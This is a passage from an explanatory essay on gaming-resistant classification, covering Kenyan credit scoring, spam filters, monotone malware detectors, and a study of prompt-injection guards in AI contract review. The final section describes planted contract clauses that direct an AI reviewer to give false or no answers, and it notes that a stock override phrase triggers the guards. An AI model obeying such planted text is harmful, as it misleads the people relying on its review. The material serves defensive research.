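The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences between people, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming. The second term grows quickly because a higher weight makes people inflate their signals more and rewards them more for each unit of inflation. The table gives the results for k = 1, with weights from Frankel and Kartik and errors calculated from the formula.

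| Judge's approach | Weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signal | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trust it as if nobody gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A judge who keeps updating the rule will settle on a weight of 0.68, which is the best weight for the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight to commit to in advance is always lower than the one reached by updating. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely worsens the fit, but it immediately reduces gaming and makes the signal more informative.

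Keeping to the lower weight is hard. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, their data will support a weight of 0.74, and switching would appear to cut the error from 0.29 to 0.26. But after people adjusted to the new weight, the error would be 0.37. Competition makes this harder, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to other banks. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that in such markets the government might have to set the lower weight.

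This model loses information because people differ in their ability to game the signal. If everyone inflated their signals equally, the judge could subtract the inflation, much as the school did by raising the bar to 140 books. The best weight approaches zero as faking gets easier but never reaches it. With k = 10, the formula gives a best weight of about 0.16 and an error of 0.77, so the signal is still useful. But any weight above about 0.26 is worse than ignoring the signal, and trusting it fully gives an error of 100.

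### Measuring what each behaviour costs to fake

Lenders in Kenya use phone records to decide who gets a loan. Around the time of the experiment, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan. Borrowers have reasons to game these systems. Björkegren and colleagues quote a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

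Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid rewards instead. They worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and registered the design in advance with the AEA RCT Registry. Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the timing of calls and texts. Each week the app offered a "challenge", with payment through mobile money. There were three kinds of week:

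- *Control weeks.* Participants received a flat payment however they used their phones, which showed their natural behaviour.
- *Single-behaviour weeks.* The app offered a random amount for each unit of one behaviour. One challenge paid 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent.
- *Scored weeks.* Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app "guessed", for example, that they were high earners. The researchers randomly assigned the characteristic, the standard or the manipulation-aware rule, and whether the rule was secret or disclosed. Under disclosure, participants saw the formula and had a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn.

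Björkegren and colleagues used the single-behaviour weeks to estimate the cost of changing each behaviour. They assumed that moving a behaviour d units away from its natural level costs a person ½cd², so each further unit costs more than the one before. Someone who earns r per unit will keep going until the next unit costs as much as it pays, which happens at d = r/c. If a reward of one cent per text leads to 29 extra texts, c is 1/29, or about 0.035. They estimated the costs of all the behaviours together, and allowed for some people finding every behaviour easier or harder to change. People at the 90th percentile of ability to change their behaviour found it twice as easy as people at the 10th.

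The costs then entered the manipulation-aware rule. To fit the standard rule, the researchers used LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors, and treated behaviour as fixed. For the other rule, they calculated how each participant would respond to any given set of weights, and chose the weights that would predict best after that response. Both rules could use at most three behaviours. These are the rules for predicting income:

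| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Weekly change for 1 cent per action | Standard weight (cents) | Manipulation-aware weight (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.480 | 2 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received, 6pm to 10pm | 0.057 | 18 | 0 | −0.121 |

The weight on calls fell by 13%, while the weight on texts sent, which are much easier to change, fell by 73%. The individual estimates of how hard each behavior is to change are imprecise. In a simpler regression, the estimated response to one cent per text was 24.5 extra texts, with a standard error of 16.1. People also responded less to penalties than to rewards, which the model does not allow for.

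### The results under secrecy and disclosure

The researchers measured each rule's error by comparing what it paid people with what it should have paid them, given their actual characteristics. The table shows the root mean squared error in dollars, pooled over eight characteristics, including income, intelligence and marital status.

| | Standard rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, nobody gaming | 3.66 | 3.74 |
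| Secret rule | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Disclosed rule | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Model's forecast for a disclosed rule | 7.78 | 4.02 |

When nobody gamed the rules, the standard rule was slightly more accurate, as expected. After disclosure, the manipulation-aware rule's error was $0.51, or 11%, lower than the standard rule's (p = 0.021). Under secrecy, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. For income alone, the manipulation-aware rule's error after disclosure was $3.48, compared with $3.68 for the standard rule, but with only 164 weekly observations this difference was not statistically significant.

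The 23% and 9.3% increases in error under disclosure both use the standard rule's error under secrecy as the baseline, and have standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. Compared with its own error under secrecy, the manipulation-aware rule's error rose 11% when people learned the rule, so this fairer comparison still favours it, but by slightly less.

Both rules were poor predictors. Phone behaviour explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so even without gaming, paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate as the standard rule. The experiment is better evidence about how disclosing a rule changes its errors than about whether these rules were worth using.

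The choice of characteristics probably also made the gap look larger than it would usually be. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say they favoured characteristics for which the two methods produced sufficiently different rules, a criterion they had not registered in advance. They also found mistakes in the cost calculations after the experiment, but they estimate that the median rule they had used still achieved 90% of the improvement available from a corrected one. The gap remained when they excluded people whose earlier single-behaviour weeks had involved the same behaviours.

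The model's forecasts in the last row greatly overestimated how much gaming would damage the standard rule, but were close for the manipulation-aware rule. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that are prone to gaming, and that precise costs may be unnecessary. To test whether rough costs would do, they asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers in the US, to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations of the disclosed income rule, using the guesses still reduced the error from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 from measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made no useful difference.

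Another simulation in the appendix comes closest to testing a fixed rule that excludes manipulable content. In it, the standard method could use only the half of the behaviours that were hardest to fake. For income, the error after disclosure was $3.60, almost as good as the manipulation-aware rule's $3.59. For intelligence, it was $4.991, slightly worse than the standard rule's $4.988, because the restriction removed useful signals along with easily faked ones. These comparisons use the same model that exaggerated the damage to the standard rule, so they may overstate the benefit of the restriction for income.

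Secrecy worked quite well in the experiment. When the rule was secret, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when people knew the rule. But participants had little chance to learn a secret rule, because the challenges changed from week to week and nobody received a secret challenge after seeing the formula for the same characteristic. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months to learn. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust defence, because information can leak and outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions.

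Retraining is the usual alternative, and it can fail badly. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a standard rule with three signals had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to the rule. With retraining on only the latest data, the error swung between about 1,500 and 4,200 in the early rounds and had not settled after 1,000 rounds. Retraining on all past data did settle, at an error of 7.19, close to the manipulation-aware rule's 6.86. A defender with a long record and time to make mistakes may therefore not need to model how hard each signal is to manipulate.

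### Which assumptions hold for text

The researchers in Nairobi could reduce the weight on texts by changing a number in a formula. A language model has no such setting for the weight of a sentence in a document. Its operator can tell it to disregard persuasion, but the instruction may not work. The operator can commit to ignoring a text by keeping it out of the model's input, as with a code reviewer that never receives the agent's explanations. This sets the weight at zero, which is below the theoretical optimum but safer than a weight the operator can't control. In Frankel and Kartik's model with k = 10, ignoring the signal adds only 0.23 to the lowest possible error, whereas trusting it fully adds 99.

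The assumptions about how much effort or money manipulation takes are more doubtful. In Nairobi, even the easiest behaviour to change took some effort or money, and each further change took more than the last. Adding a sentence to a document takes almost no effort, and adding a second takes no more. Most of the effort goes into finding wording that works, which anyone can then copy. There is also little reason to expect the effect on the verdict to be proportional to the amount of added text, since one line may reverse it. A formula in which the required effort rises smoothly therefore describes steering poorly, although its limiting case, in which faking takes almost no effort and the best weight is nearly zero, fits rather well.

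The effect of gaming also depends on who is better at it. Gaming can make a signal more useful if those are the people a judge wants to reward, as when able students find it easier to prepare for a test. In one of the appendix's simulations, gaming reduced the standard rule's squared error from 24.6 to 20.5 when the people to be rewarded found it easier, but raised it to 80.1 when they found it harder. Safety checks probably resemble the second case, because someone submitting a harmful item has much more reason to work on the accompanying text than someone submitting a harmless one.

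Penalties can deter faking even when the change itself takes no effort. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the risk of an audit as a factor the theory has neglected. ICML's threat to reject every paper by an author who uses prompt injection deters the practice if the organisers detect enough cases and authors care about their reputations. Such a threat is weaker against an anonymous attacker with a disposable account, who has less to lose.

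Some changes to a harmful text make it less harmful, so the writer has a reason to avoid them. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to malware. The spammer can reword the rest of the message freely, but removing the link defeats the purpose of sending it.

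## Spam and malware filters that added harmless content cannot mislead

A spammer who has to keep the link can still surround it with other text. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, identified only two ways to get past a Bayesian spam filter, such as the naive Bayes filter in Dalvi and colleagues' game. The spammer can add more good words, which is steering, or use fewer bad ones, which is evasion. Researchers have since built learned classifiers that added content cannot mislead, and have measured how much detection these classifiers give up.

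### How good words outweigh bad ones

The score that a naive Bayes filter compares with its threshold is

log(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + the sum, over the message's words, of log(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word then raises the score if it is more common in spam and lowers the score if it is more common in legitimate mail.

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the threshold is 1, and a message contains three words that are each ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. With logarithms to base 10, each word adds 1, so the message scores 3 and the filter blocks it. If the spammer appends three words that are each ten times as common in legitimate mail, the score falls to 0 and the message gets through, even though the first three words still add 3.

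People disagreed about whether spammers could find words that would get their messages past a filter. Paul Graham argued in 2002 that the most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the terms they use at work, which a spammer has no way of knowing. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that companies' opinions seemed to depend on whether they sold Bayesian filters. In his 2004 tests, adding random words got only 0.04% of the altered messages delivered. A sender who could see which messages had arrived did better, and after 10,000 attempts on one user had found a small set of words that worked.

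*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) reports a larger test on mail that Hotmail users had labelled. Lowd and Meek trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages and tested them on 10,000 later ones. The maximum entropy filter also adds up word weights, but its training chooses the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

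| What the spammer had to go on | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Made spam easier to catch | Made spam easier to catch |
| Public text and old spam | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 test messages to the filter | 59 | 20 |
| More than 60,000 test messages to the filter | 29 | 9 |

Adding random words to spam backfired because a lot of spam already contained them. The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two, missing 31% less spam when both wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. But it gave some harmless words much larger weights, so a spammer who could test messages against it needed to add far fewer words to get one through. Anyone choosing between the two filters on ordinary accuracy would have picked the one that was easier to manipulate with feedback.

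Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found. Their attacks had cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%, and retraining on examples of the attacks brought it back to within about 1.5% of its original level. However, the spam in the final test drew on the same word lists as the spam in the retraining data, so the result shows only that retraining works against lists the filter has already been trained on. Attackers can also target the retraining. Graham-Cumming describes a test by Stern, Mason and Shepherd in which adding common English words to the training spam reduced the share of blocked messages that really were spam from 84% to 67%.

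### Checks on the sender's domain

Mail providers also check where a message came from, mainly using three standards, and persuasive wording has no effect on the result. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server attaches a cryptographic signature, which the recipient's server verifies using a key that the domain publishes. DMARC checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the owner ask other providers to reject messages that fail. If a bank has set up all three properly, a message that forges its address will fail the DMARC check.

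These checks establish which domain sent a message, but not whether its content is truthful. Spammers can register and correctly authenticate their own domains, and a thief can use a stolen account to send mail from a genuine domain. The checks can also fail on legitimate mail, for example when a mailing list forwards a message from a new server or changes its text. They are good at stopping forged sender domains but would make a poor spam filter on their own.

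Some filters use a model to decide when to check the sender's domain. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of a filter that looks for a bank's logo and checks whether the message came from that bank's domain. The domain check is sound, but the filter does not run it if the model fails to recognise an altered logo.

### A score that can only rise

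Another approach is to let the classifier read the content, but prevent any addition from lowering its score. Suppose a detector describes each item by a list of features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and gives it a score f(x), where a higher score means more suspicious. Write x ≤ x′ if no feature is lower in x′ than in x. The classifier is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

If an attacker can only raise feature values, the classifier's score can never fall, so a blocked item stays blocked even if the attacker knows exactly how the classifier works.

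Suppose a malware detector checks for three features, each worth 1 if present and 0 if not: the program deletes backups (D), it has no trusted signature (U), and it has a help menu (H). Harmless programs tend to have help menus, so an ordinary classifier might learn the score 3D + 2U − 4H and block anything that scores 4 or more. A monotone classifier can't use negative weights, so it might learn 3D + 2U.

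| Program | D, U, H | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 1, 1, 0 | 5, blocked | 5, blocked |
| The same malware with a help menu | 1, 1, 1 | 1, allowed | 5, blocked |
| Backup tool from a small developer | 1, 1, 1 | 1, allowed | 5, blocked |

The monotone classifier stops the attack, but it also blocks the honest developer's backup tool. Raising the threshold to let the tool through would also let the malware through, with or without the menu. A classifier that ignores harmless features has to ignore them in honest programs too, so it loses any useful information they carry.

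### What immunity cost in a test on a million programs

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured this loss for malware. They started with the yes-or-no features of an existing detector and asked how easily an attacker could change each one without breaking the malware. They dropped the features that are easy to change in both directions and kept the rest, including those that are easy to change in only one.

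A program's list of imported functions is a one-way feature, because attackers can import functions they don't use but can't easily drop the ones the malware needs. Digital signatures are easy to remove and hard to obtain, so the feature records that a trusted signature is missing. Incer and colleagues excluded the internet addresses a program contacts, because an attacker can move to another address. They also replaced the separate features for each packer, a tool that hides a program's contents, with a single feature for the use of any packer, because switching packers is easy. They kept eight of the 13 categories, with about half of the original 200,000 features.

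The data came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and covered 1.1 million programs between 2011 and 2014. A program counted as malicious if at least four products flagged it. For each of five dates, Incer and colleagues trained their classifiers on 500,000 earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. They also tried a combined classifier that blocks a program if either the ordinary or the monotone classifier does. They used stricter thresholds for this one to keep the total number of false alarms about the same. The table shows averages over the five dates.

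| Classifier | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Detection that added features cannot reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all features | 0.9% | 74.6% | None guaranteed |
| Monotone, reduced features | 1.0% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| Combined | 1.0% | 75.2% | 56.0% |

The monotone classifier's loss in detection, given in the abstract as "approximately 13%", is in percentage points; it caught 17% less malware than the ordinary classifier. The loss ranged from 8 points at one date to 20 at another. It reflects both dropping half the features and adding the monotone constraint. Incer and colleagues did not test the two separately, so the constraint alone may account for less than 13 points.

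The break-even formula also applies to these figures, with the monotone classifier in place of the fixed rule. If tailored attacks always get past the ordinary classifier and never past the monotone one, the formula reduces to (m − r) / m, which is the relative loss. The monotone classifier then catches more attacks if over 17% of them are tailored. The assumption about the ordinary classifier is pessimistic but not absurd. Incer and colleagues did not attack either classifier themselves, but they cite earlier work in which changing five features on average was enough to evade such a detector.

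The combined classifier is better still in most conditions. It catches as much untailored malware as the ordinary classifier, and an attacker who adds features can defeat only its ordinary half. By the same formula, the monotone classifier alone catches more only when tailored attacks reach roughly 70% of the total.

A monotone classifier can still go out of date. When Incer and colleagues tested classifiers trained on data up to March 2013 against scans from June 2014, the monotone one caught 44% of the malware and the ordinary one caught 47%, with false-positive rates of around 4% to 5%.

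### Monotone models in Microsoft's antivirus

Microsoft deployed its first monotone models in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, inspired by the work of Incer and colleagues, and had three by 2019. They detected less malware overall than its ordinary models, so Microsoft ran them alongside those models. It reported in 2019 that one of the three was blocking malware that nothing else caught on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This suggests that attackers do add harmless features to malware, but Microsoft gives no false-positive rate, so it is hard to tell how often the models also block harmless files.

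Microsoft's experience also casts some doubt on Incer and colleagues' assumption that attackers could not feasibly get malware signed by a trusted party. Microsoft names several malware families that carried trusted certificates, in many cases because the attackers had posed as a legitimate business to the authority that issues them. But Incer and colleagues counted as trusted only well-known signers with a clean record, which is a much harder standard to meet than having a valid certificate. Microsoft's monotone models avoid the problem by ignoring certificates.

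Many of Defender's models also run in the cloud. Attackers used to test new malware privately against antivirus software until it passed, but to test it against these models they have to send it to Microsoft, which can watch them. This also helps the ordinary models, because Lowd and Meek's filters were much easier to get past when attackers could send test messages first.

### Neural networks with no negative weights

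The same constraint works in neural networks. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues trained malware and spam models, setting any negative weight to zero after each training step (*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, 2018). Such a model treats an item as harmless by default and blocks it only if it has enough suspicious features. Signs of harmlessness help set the threshold during training but have no effect afterwards.

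Both malware detectors were trained on two million files. MalConv is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and the other detector looks for particular short sequences of bytes. The spam filters used public collections of email from 2006 and 2007. In the table, precision is the share of blocked items that were harmful, and the last column shows how often an attacker with full knowledge of the model succeeded by adding content. Each cell gives the ordinary model's result first and the non-negative model's second.

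| Model | Detection rate | Precision | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 97.2%, 88.8% | 91.3%, 90.8% | 95.4%, 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 98.7%, 88.5% | 92.6%, 91.5% | 100%, 0% |
| Spam, 2006 | 99.3%, 82.0% | 97.4%, 91.2% | 100%, 0% |
| Spam, 2007 | 99.9%, 94.0% | 99.9%, 96.2% | 100%, 0% |

For malware, the constraint lowered the detection rate by 8 to 10 points and hardly changed the number of false alarms, so the non-negative models detect more attacks overall once about one in ten is tailored. For spam, it lowered both detection and precision. The 2006 figures imply that the non-negative filter blocked about three times as many legitimate messages as the ordinary one, while catching less spam. Words typical of legitimate mail are evidently useful evidence. But adding seven words got all the spam past the ordinary 2006 filter, and adding four was enough in 2007.

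MalConv's 0.6% should have been zero. The network processes files at a fixed length and fills out shorter ones with a padding symbol. Malicious files in the training data were probably smaller on average, so the model had learned to treat padding as slightly suspicious. Adding content to a small file replaced some of the padding and lowered the score, and random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. The guarantee covered additions to the features the model received, but adding to the file removed one of those features, the padding. Fleshman and colleagues suggest preventing padding from affecting the score. A defender who relies on this kind of guarantee has to check how the system turns an item into features, as well as the model itself.

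### A harder test on Android apps

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) ran a more demanding test of monotone detectors in *More Is Never Less*. Using 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, they trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on 30 months of later apps, retraining every month. Five simulated attackers added up to 100 fragments of harmless code to each malicious app. The strongest attacker, which knew everything about the detector, got more than 95% of previously detected malware past ten of the 11 established non-monotone detectors. None of the five attackers got any previously detected malware past a monotone detector.

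Herzog and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines the detection rate and precision into one score out of 100. The constraint reduced F1 by 18% to 65%, depending on the design. Constraining only part of a network was worse than constraining all of it or none of it. When they constrained only the final layer of one network, its F1 fell from 37.5 to 17.5, and the strongest attack still succeeded every time because added features could weaken the signals before they reached that layer.

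Part of the loss in detection comes from which features the detector uses. With a fixed list of 10,000 features, 32% of malicious apps had only listed features that were also all present in some single harmless app. A monotone detector can't block such an app without blocking the harmless one too. Herzog and colleagues' detector, MalSets, has no fixed list, which cuts that share to 3%. It uses a general text encoder to turn each feature into numbers separately, so nothing else in the app can affect those numbers. It then takes the highest value on each of 200 measures across the app's features and adds these values up with non-negative weights. A new feature can raise these highest values but never lower them.

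MalSets reached an F1 of 38.4, compared with 48.1 for the same design without the constraint. It still did better than 10 of the 12 established detectors, so a better design can make up for much of the performance lost by making a detector immune.

Monthly retraining was a stronger alternative. In a separate test, the attacker altered every malicious app, and the altered apps became candidates for the retraining data. The unconstrained version's F1 fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep the altered apps out of that data. MalSets stayed at 38.4. Even with every malicious app altered, immunity raised F1 by only 2 to 8 points over monthly retraining, and it lowered F1 by 10 points when nobody was attacking. The case for a monotone detector is stronger when the defender can't get the 400 newly labelled apps that this retraining required every month.

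### Removing, rewriting and explaining

Gimenez and colleagues stated the guarantee in general form. A defender lists the changes an attacker can make, and a detector is robust to that list if no combination of those changes can turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one. They proved that a monotone classifier is robust if the listed changes can only raise the values of its features. They also proved the converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier on some set of features. The converse has limited practical use because its proof constructs those features from the detector's own scores, which doesn't help a defender find them.

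A monotone filter does not limit changes that are not on the list, so it does nothing to stop a spammer from using fewer bad words, the second of Graham's two methods. Fleshman and colleagues set rewritten spam aside. Rewriting is harder for malware authors, whose programs need certain functions to do any damage. In the break-even calculation, the share of attackers who can switch to another route is therefore probably much larger for spam than for malware.

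A carefully designed filter can also resist some kinds of rewriting. For example, a feature that counts uses of two equivalent system functions together does not change when an attacker replaces one with the other. Gimenez and colleagues built a detector that learns such groupings from examples of attacks, but it protects only against the kinds of change in those examples.

Packing is a more serious gap because it hides the features from any detector that only reads the file. The usual solution is to run the program and watch what it does. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the constraint to the log of a program's actions, so each new line can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious but never lower it. Harmless activity therefore can't offset an earlier increase, even if the program is legitimate and has been running for a long time.

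The guarantee also doesn't cover added suspicious content, so someone who can add it to another person's message or program may get that message or program blocked. Herzog and colleagues warn of a related attack on training, in which harmless items with malicious features mistrain the detector.

Monotonicity suits cases where one bad part makes the whole item harmful, whatever surrounds it. A program that steals passwords is malware even if it also works as a calculator. Text is often different, because context can change what a passage means. A bank might email its customers a copy of a scam message with a warning not to reply to it. The warning is added content, so a monotone filter that blocks the scam must also block the bank's email.

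## Contract review: five text patterns against eleven classifiers and two language models

Contracts, like the bank's warning about a scam, are hard to judge by their wording alone. Most clauses tell somebody to do something, and some harmless ones now address the AI systems that companies use to review contracts. But the other party can also write a clause to influence that review. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tested how well different checks find such clauses. Five fixed text patterns did about as well as eleven small classifiers, but two large language models did far better than either.

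Heimann and colleagues work for Ivo, which sells AI contract review, according to CodeX TechIndex's *Ivo*. The company benefits if language models prove able to protect such a product. But other researchers can check much of the result, because one of the two contract collections is public and the team released its planted texts and prompts.

Few cases of planted instructions in contracts have been documented, so the team wrote its own instructions. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports a precedent from litigation, in which a US judge took away a plaintiff's right to file electronically because he had hidden text in a court filing telling any AI that processed it to side with him.

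### The contracts and the planted texts

The first collection contains 683 commercial contracts from Ivo's business, nearly half of them software subscriptions. The second is CUAD, a public set of 510 contracts that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Heimann and colleagues treated every unmodified contract as harmless, so they counted any alarm on one as a false positive.

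The eleven classifiers are prompt-injection guards, small models that developers run on incoming text before a larger model processes it. Most can read only 512 tokens at a time, so the team split each contract into chunks and counted the contract as flagged if any chunk scored above 0.5, the guards' default threshold. This rule is monotone, meaning that adding chunks can never clear a flagged contract. However, longer contracts are more likely to be flagged by mistake. The median contract has 13 chunks, and if each harmless chunk had an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, 12% of harmless contracts that long would be flagged.

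Heimann and colleagues wrote 14 short texts about a single review question, whether the contract commits a party to measurable service levels:

- *Nine instructions to the AI reviewer.* They direct it to give a false answer, give no answer or use only certain evidence. Four are blunt, and five are written in the style of a contract clause or a drafting note.
- *Three claims.* These say that the question has already been settled or lies outside the contract, but don't tell the reviewer to do anything.
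- *Two harmless controls.* One is an ordinary clause about sending notices. The other asks any AI reviewer to include the contract's effective date in its answers.

They added each text to 60 contracts from each collection, which gave 840 altered contracts per collection.

### Comparing each contract with itself

A guard's score often depended more on the contract than on the text added to it. In one collection, the contract explained 97.6% of the variation in the scores of the guard ProtectAI v2, and the added text explained almost none. Comparing altered contracts with different, clean contracts would mostly have measured differences between the contracts.

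The team therefore compared each altered contract with its original. The paired AUC is the share of these pairs in which the altered version gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. If the altered version scores higher in six pairs out of ten, ties in two and scores lower in two, the paired AUC is 0.7. A guard that ignores the added text would have a paired AUC of about 0.5, the same as chance, and a perfect one would have a paired AUC of 1.

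The controls, which add harmless text to a contract, show whether a guard is reacting to the attack or to any added text. Horizon Labs, a guard trained on injections in documents, had the highest paired AUC of the eleven classifiers, at 0.898 on Ivo's contracts. But its paired AUC for the harmless texts was 0.833, so much of its high score came from detecting additions of any kind.

### The results

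Each cell gives the result for Ivo's contracts first and CUAD second. The paired AUC and detection rates cover the nine instructions. The last column uses a threshold at which each guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless contracts.

| Check | Harmless contracts flagged | Paired AUC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.39%, 100% | 0.681, 0.563 | 0.0%, 3.0% |
| deepset | 91.36%, 100% | 0.828, 0.588 | 1.7%, 2.0% |
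| TestSavant | 78.62%, 78.04% | 0.476, 0.646 | 1.3%, 6.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61%, 42.55% | 0.369, 0.519 | 0.0%, 2.0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.42%, 6.08% | 0.702, 0.652 | 2.8%, 23.5% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37%, 11.76% | 0.898, 0.888 | 38.0%, 31.5% |
| PIGuard | 8.64%, 11.96% | 0.700, 0.795 | 4.6%, 31.3% |
| Wolf Defender | 4.98%, 4.12% | 0.648, 0.682 | 2.8%, 2.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 1.02%, 0.20% | 0.729, 0.656 | 21.3%, 23.9% |
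| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59%, 2.35% | 0.504, 0.506 | 0.7%, 3.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.00%, 0.00% | 0.513, 0.493 | 0.4%, 0.2% |
| Five text patterns | 0.29%, 0.00% | No score to rank | 22.2%, 22.2% (no threshold) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.67%, 5.00% | 0.982, 0.969 | Not available at 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.00%, 0.00% | 1.000, 1.000 | Not available at 1% |

Suppose a company reviews 10,000 contracts and 100 of them contain a planted instruction. At the rates for Ivo's contracts, the five patterns would catch about 22 of the 100 and raise 29 false alarms. DistilBERT would raise more than 9,000 false alarms, and Horizon Labs about 1,500 at its default threshold. Heimann and colleagues recommend that guards alert a lawyer instead of blocking the review, but few lawyers would keep reading alerts that were nearly always wrong.

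The language models' false-positive rates are less certain than the table suggests. Haiku's rates are 1 in 60 and 3 in 60, and no whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510 gives those percentages. The two models were therefore probably tested on a much smaller sample than the guards, perhaps the 60 contracts used for the planted texts. If so, Opus could have no false positives on either collection and still have a true rate of nearly 5%.

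### What it means that no guard dominates the patterns

Heimann and colleagues report that no guard Pareto-dominates the five patterns, meaning that none is at least as good on both false positives and detection and better on at least one. Prompt Guard 2 22M raised no false alarms but caught almost nothing. Horizon Labs caught more than the patterns but also wrongly flagged more contracts.

This is a weaker claim than saying the patterns are better. A company willing to accept false alarms on 1% of its contracts would catch more attacks with Horizon Labs than with the patterns.

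The patterns' 22.2% detection rate is also a poor guide to how they would do against other attacks. It equals two of the nine instructions, presumably the two containing the best-known phrase for overriding a model's instructions. The team wrote the patterns before scoring any contracts, but drew on the same published vocabulary for both the patterns and the attacks. The patterns would have caught all nine instructions if every one had used that phrase, and probably none if none had.

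### Why the guards failed

Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences from interchangeable parts to separate what an instruction does from how it is worded. Some sentences told the reviewer to do something harmful, and others made a harmless request in a matching style. For nine of the eleven guards, the share of harmful sentences flagged was either less than 10 percentage points above the share of harmless sentences flagged or below it. The best guard, Wolf Defender, had a gap of 28 points, compared with 94 for Haiku and 98 for Opus.

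Stock phrases had a much larger effect. Putting the best-known override phrase in front of a sentence raised Prompt Guard 2 86M's average score from 0.04 to 0.94. This guard had learned something similar to the five patterns, which may be why its detection rate is so close to theirs. ProtectAI v2 reacted almost as strongly to a standard legal opening, "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof", which helps explain why it flagged so many ordinary contracts. DistilBERT and deepset flagged nearly any passage longer than about 20 tokens.

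The guards also missed instructions in long text that they could detect in isolation. ProtectAI v1 detected three of the four blunt instructions when given them alone, but flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained those three. Splitting contracts into shorter chunks would not have helped with the instructions written like contract clauses, because most guards missed the majority of those even in isolation.

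Some of these failures are outside what the guards' makers promise. Meta's *PromptGuard 2* describes a model trained to recognise specific patterns and phrases common in explicit attacks. According to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's own, Meta dropped a category for injections because it was too broad to be useful. The 86M version caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on Meta's private English test, which used direct attacks on chatbots rather than contract clauses. Meta also advises developers to fine-tune the guard on their own kind of text, but the contract study used every guard as supplied.

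A detector's performance on one kind of text poorly predicts its performance on another. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the data that tools return to AI agents. At a 1% false-positive rate, Horizon Labs caught 82% of injections in one set of simulated tasks and 100% in another, far more than on contracts. Wolf Defender caught 74% and 91% in the same two sets, but under 3% on contracts. Liu traced the differences to the form of the training data. PIGuard caught 95% of injections on a benchmark that had supplied 1,116 of its training examples, but 2% in the first set of agent tasks. Training on an attack's wording made no difference when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

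Just asking a different question about the same contracts changed the ranking. When Heimann and colleagues switched the question from service levels to confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's paired AUC rose from 0.369 to 0.765, and deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631.

Simple checks have beaten small classifiers elsewhere too. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, included a test in which the harmless prompts imitated the vocabulary of attacks. A learned model that only weighs words by their frequency got the best overall score. ProtectAI v2 caught none of the attacks in that test at a 1% false-positive rate. But on a broader test of harmful and harmless requests, the word-frequency model scored well below the larger classifiers.

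### Using the cheaper model first

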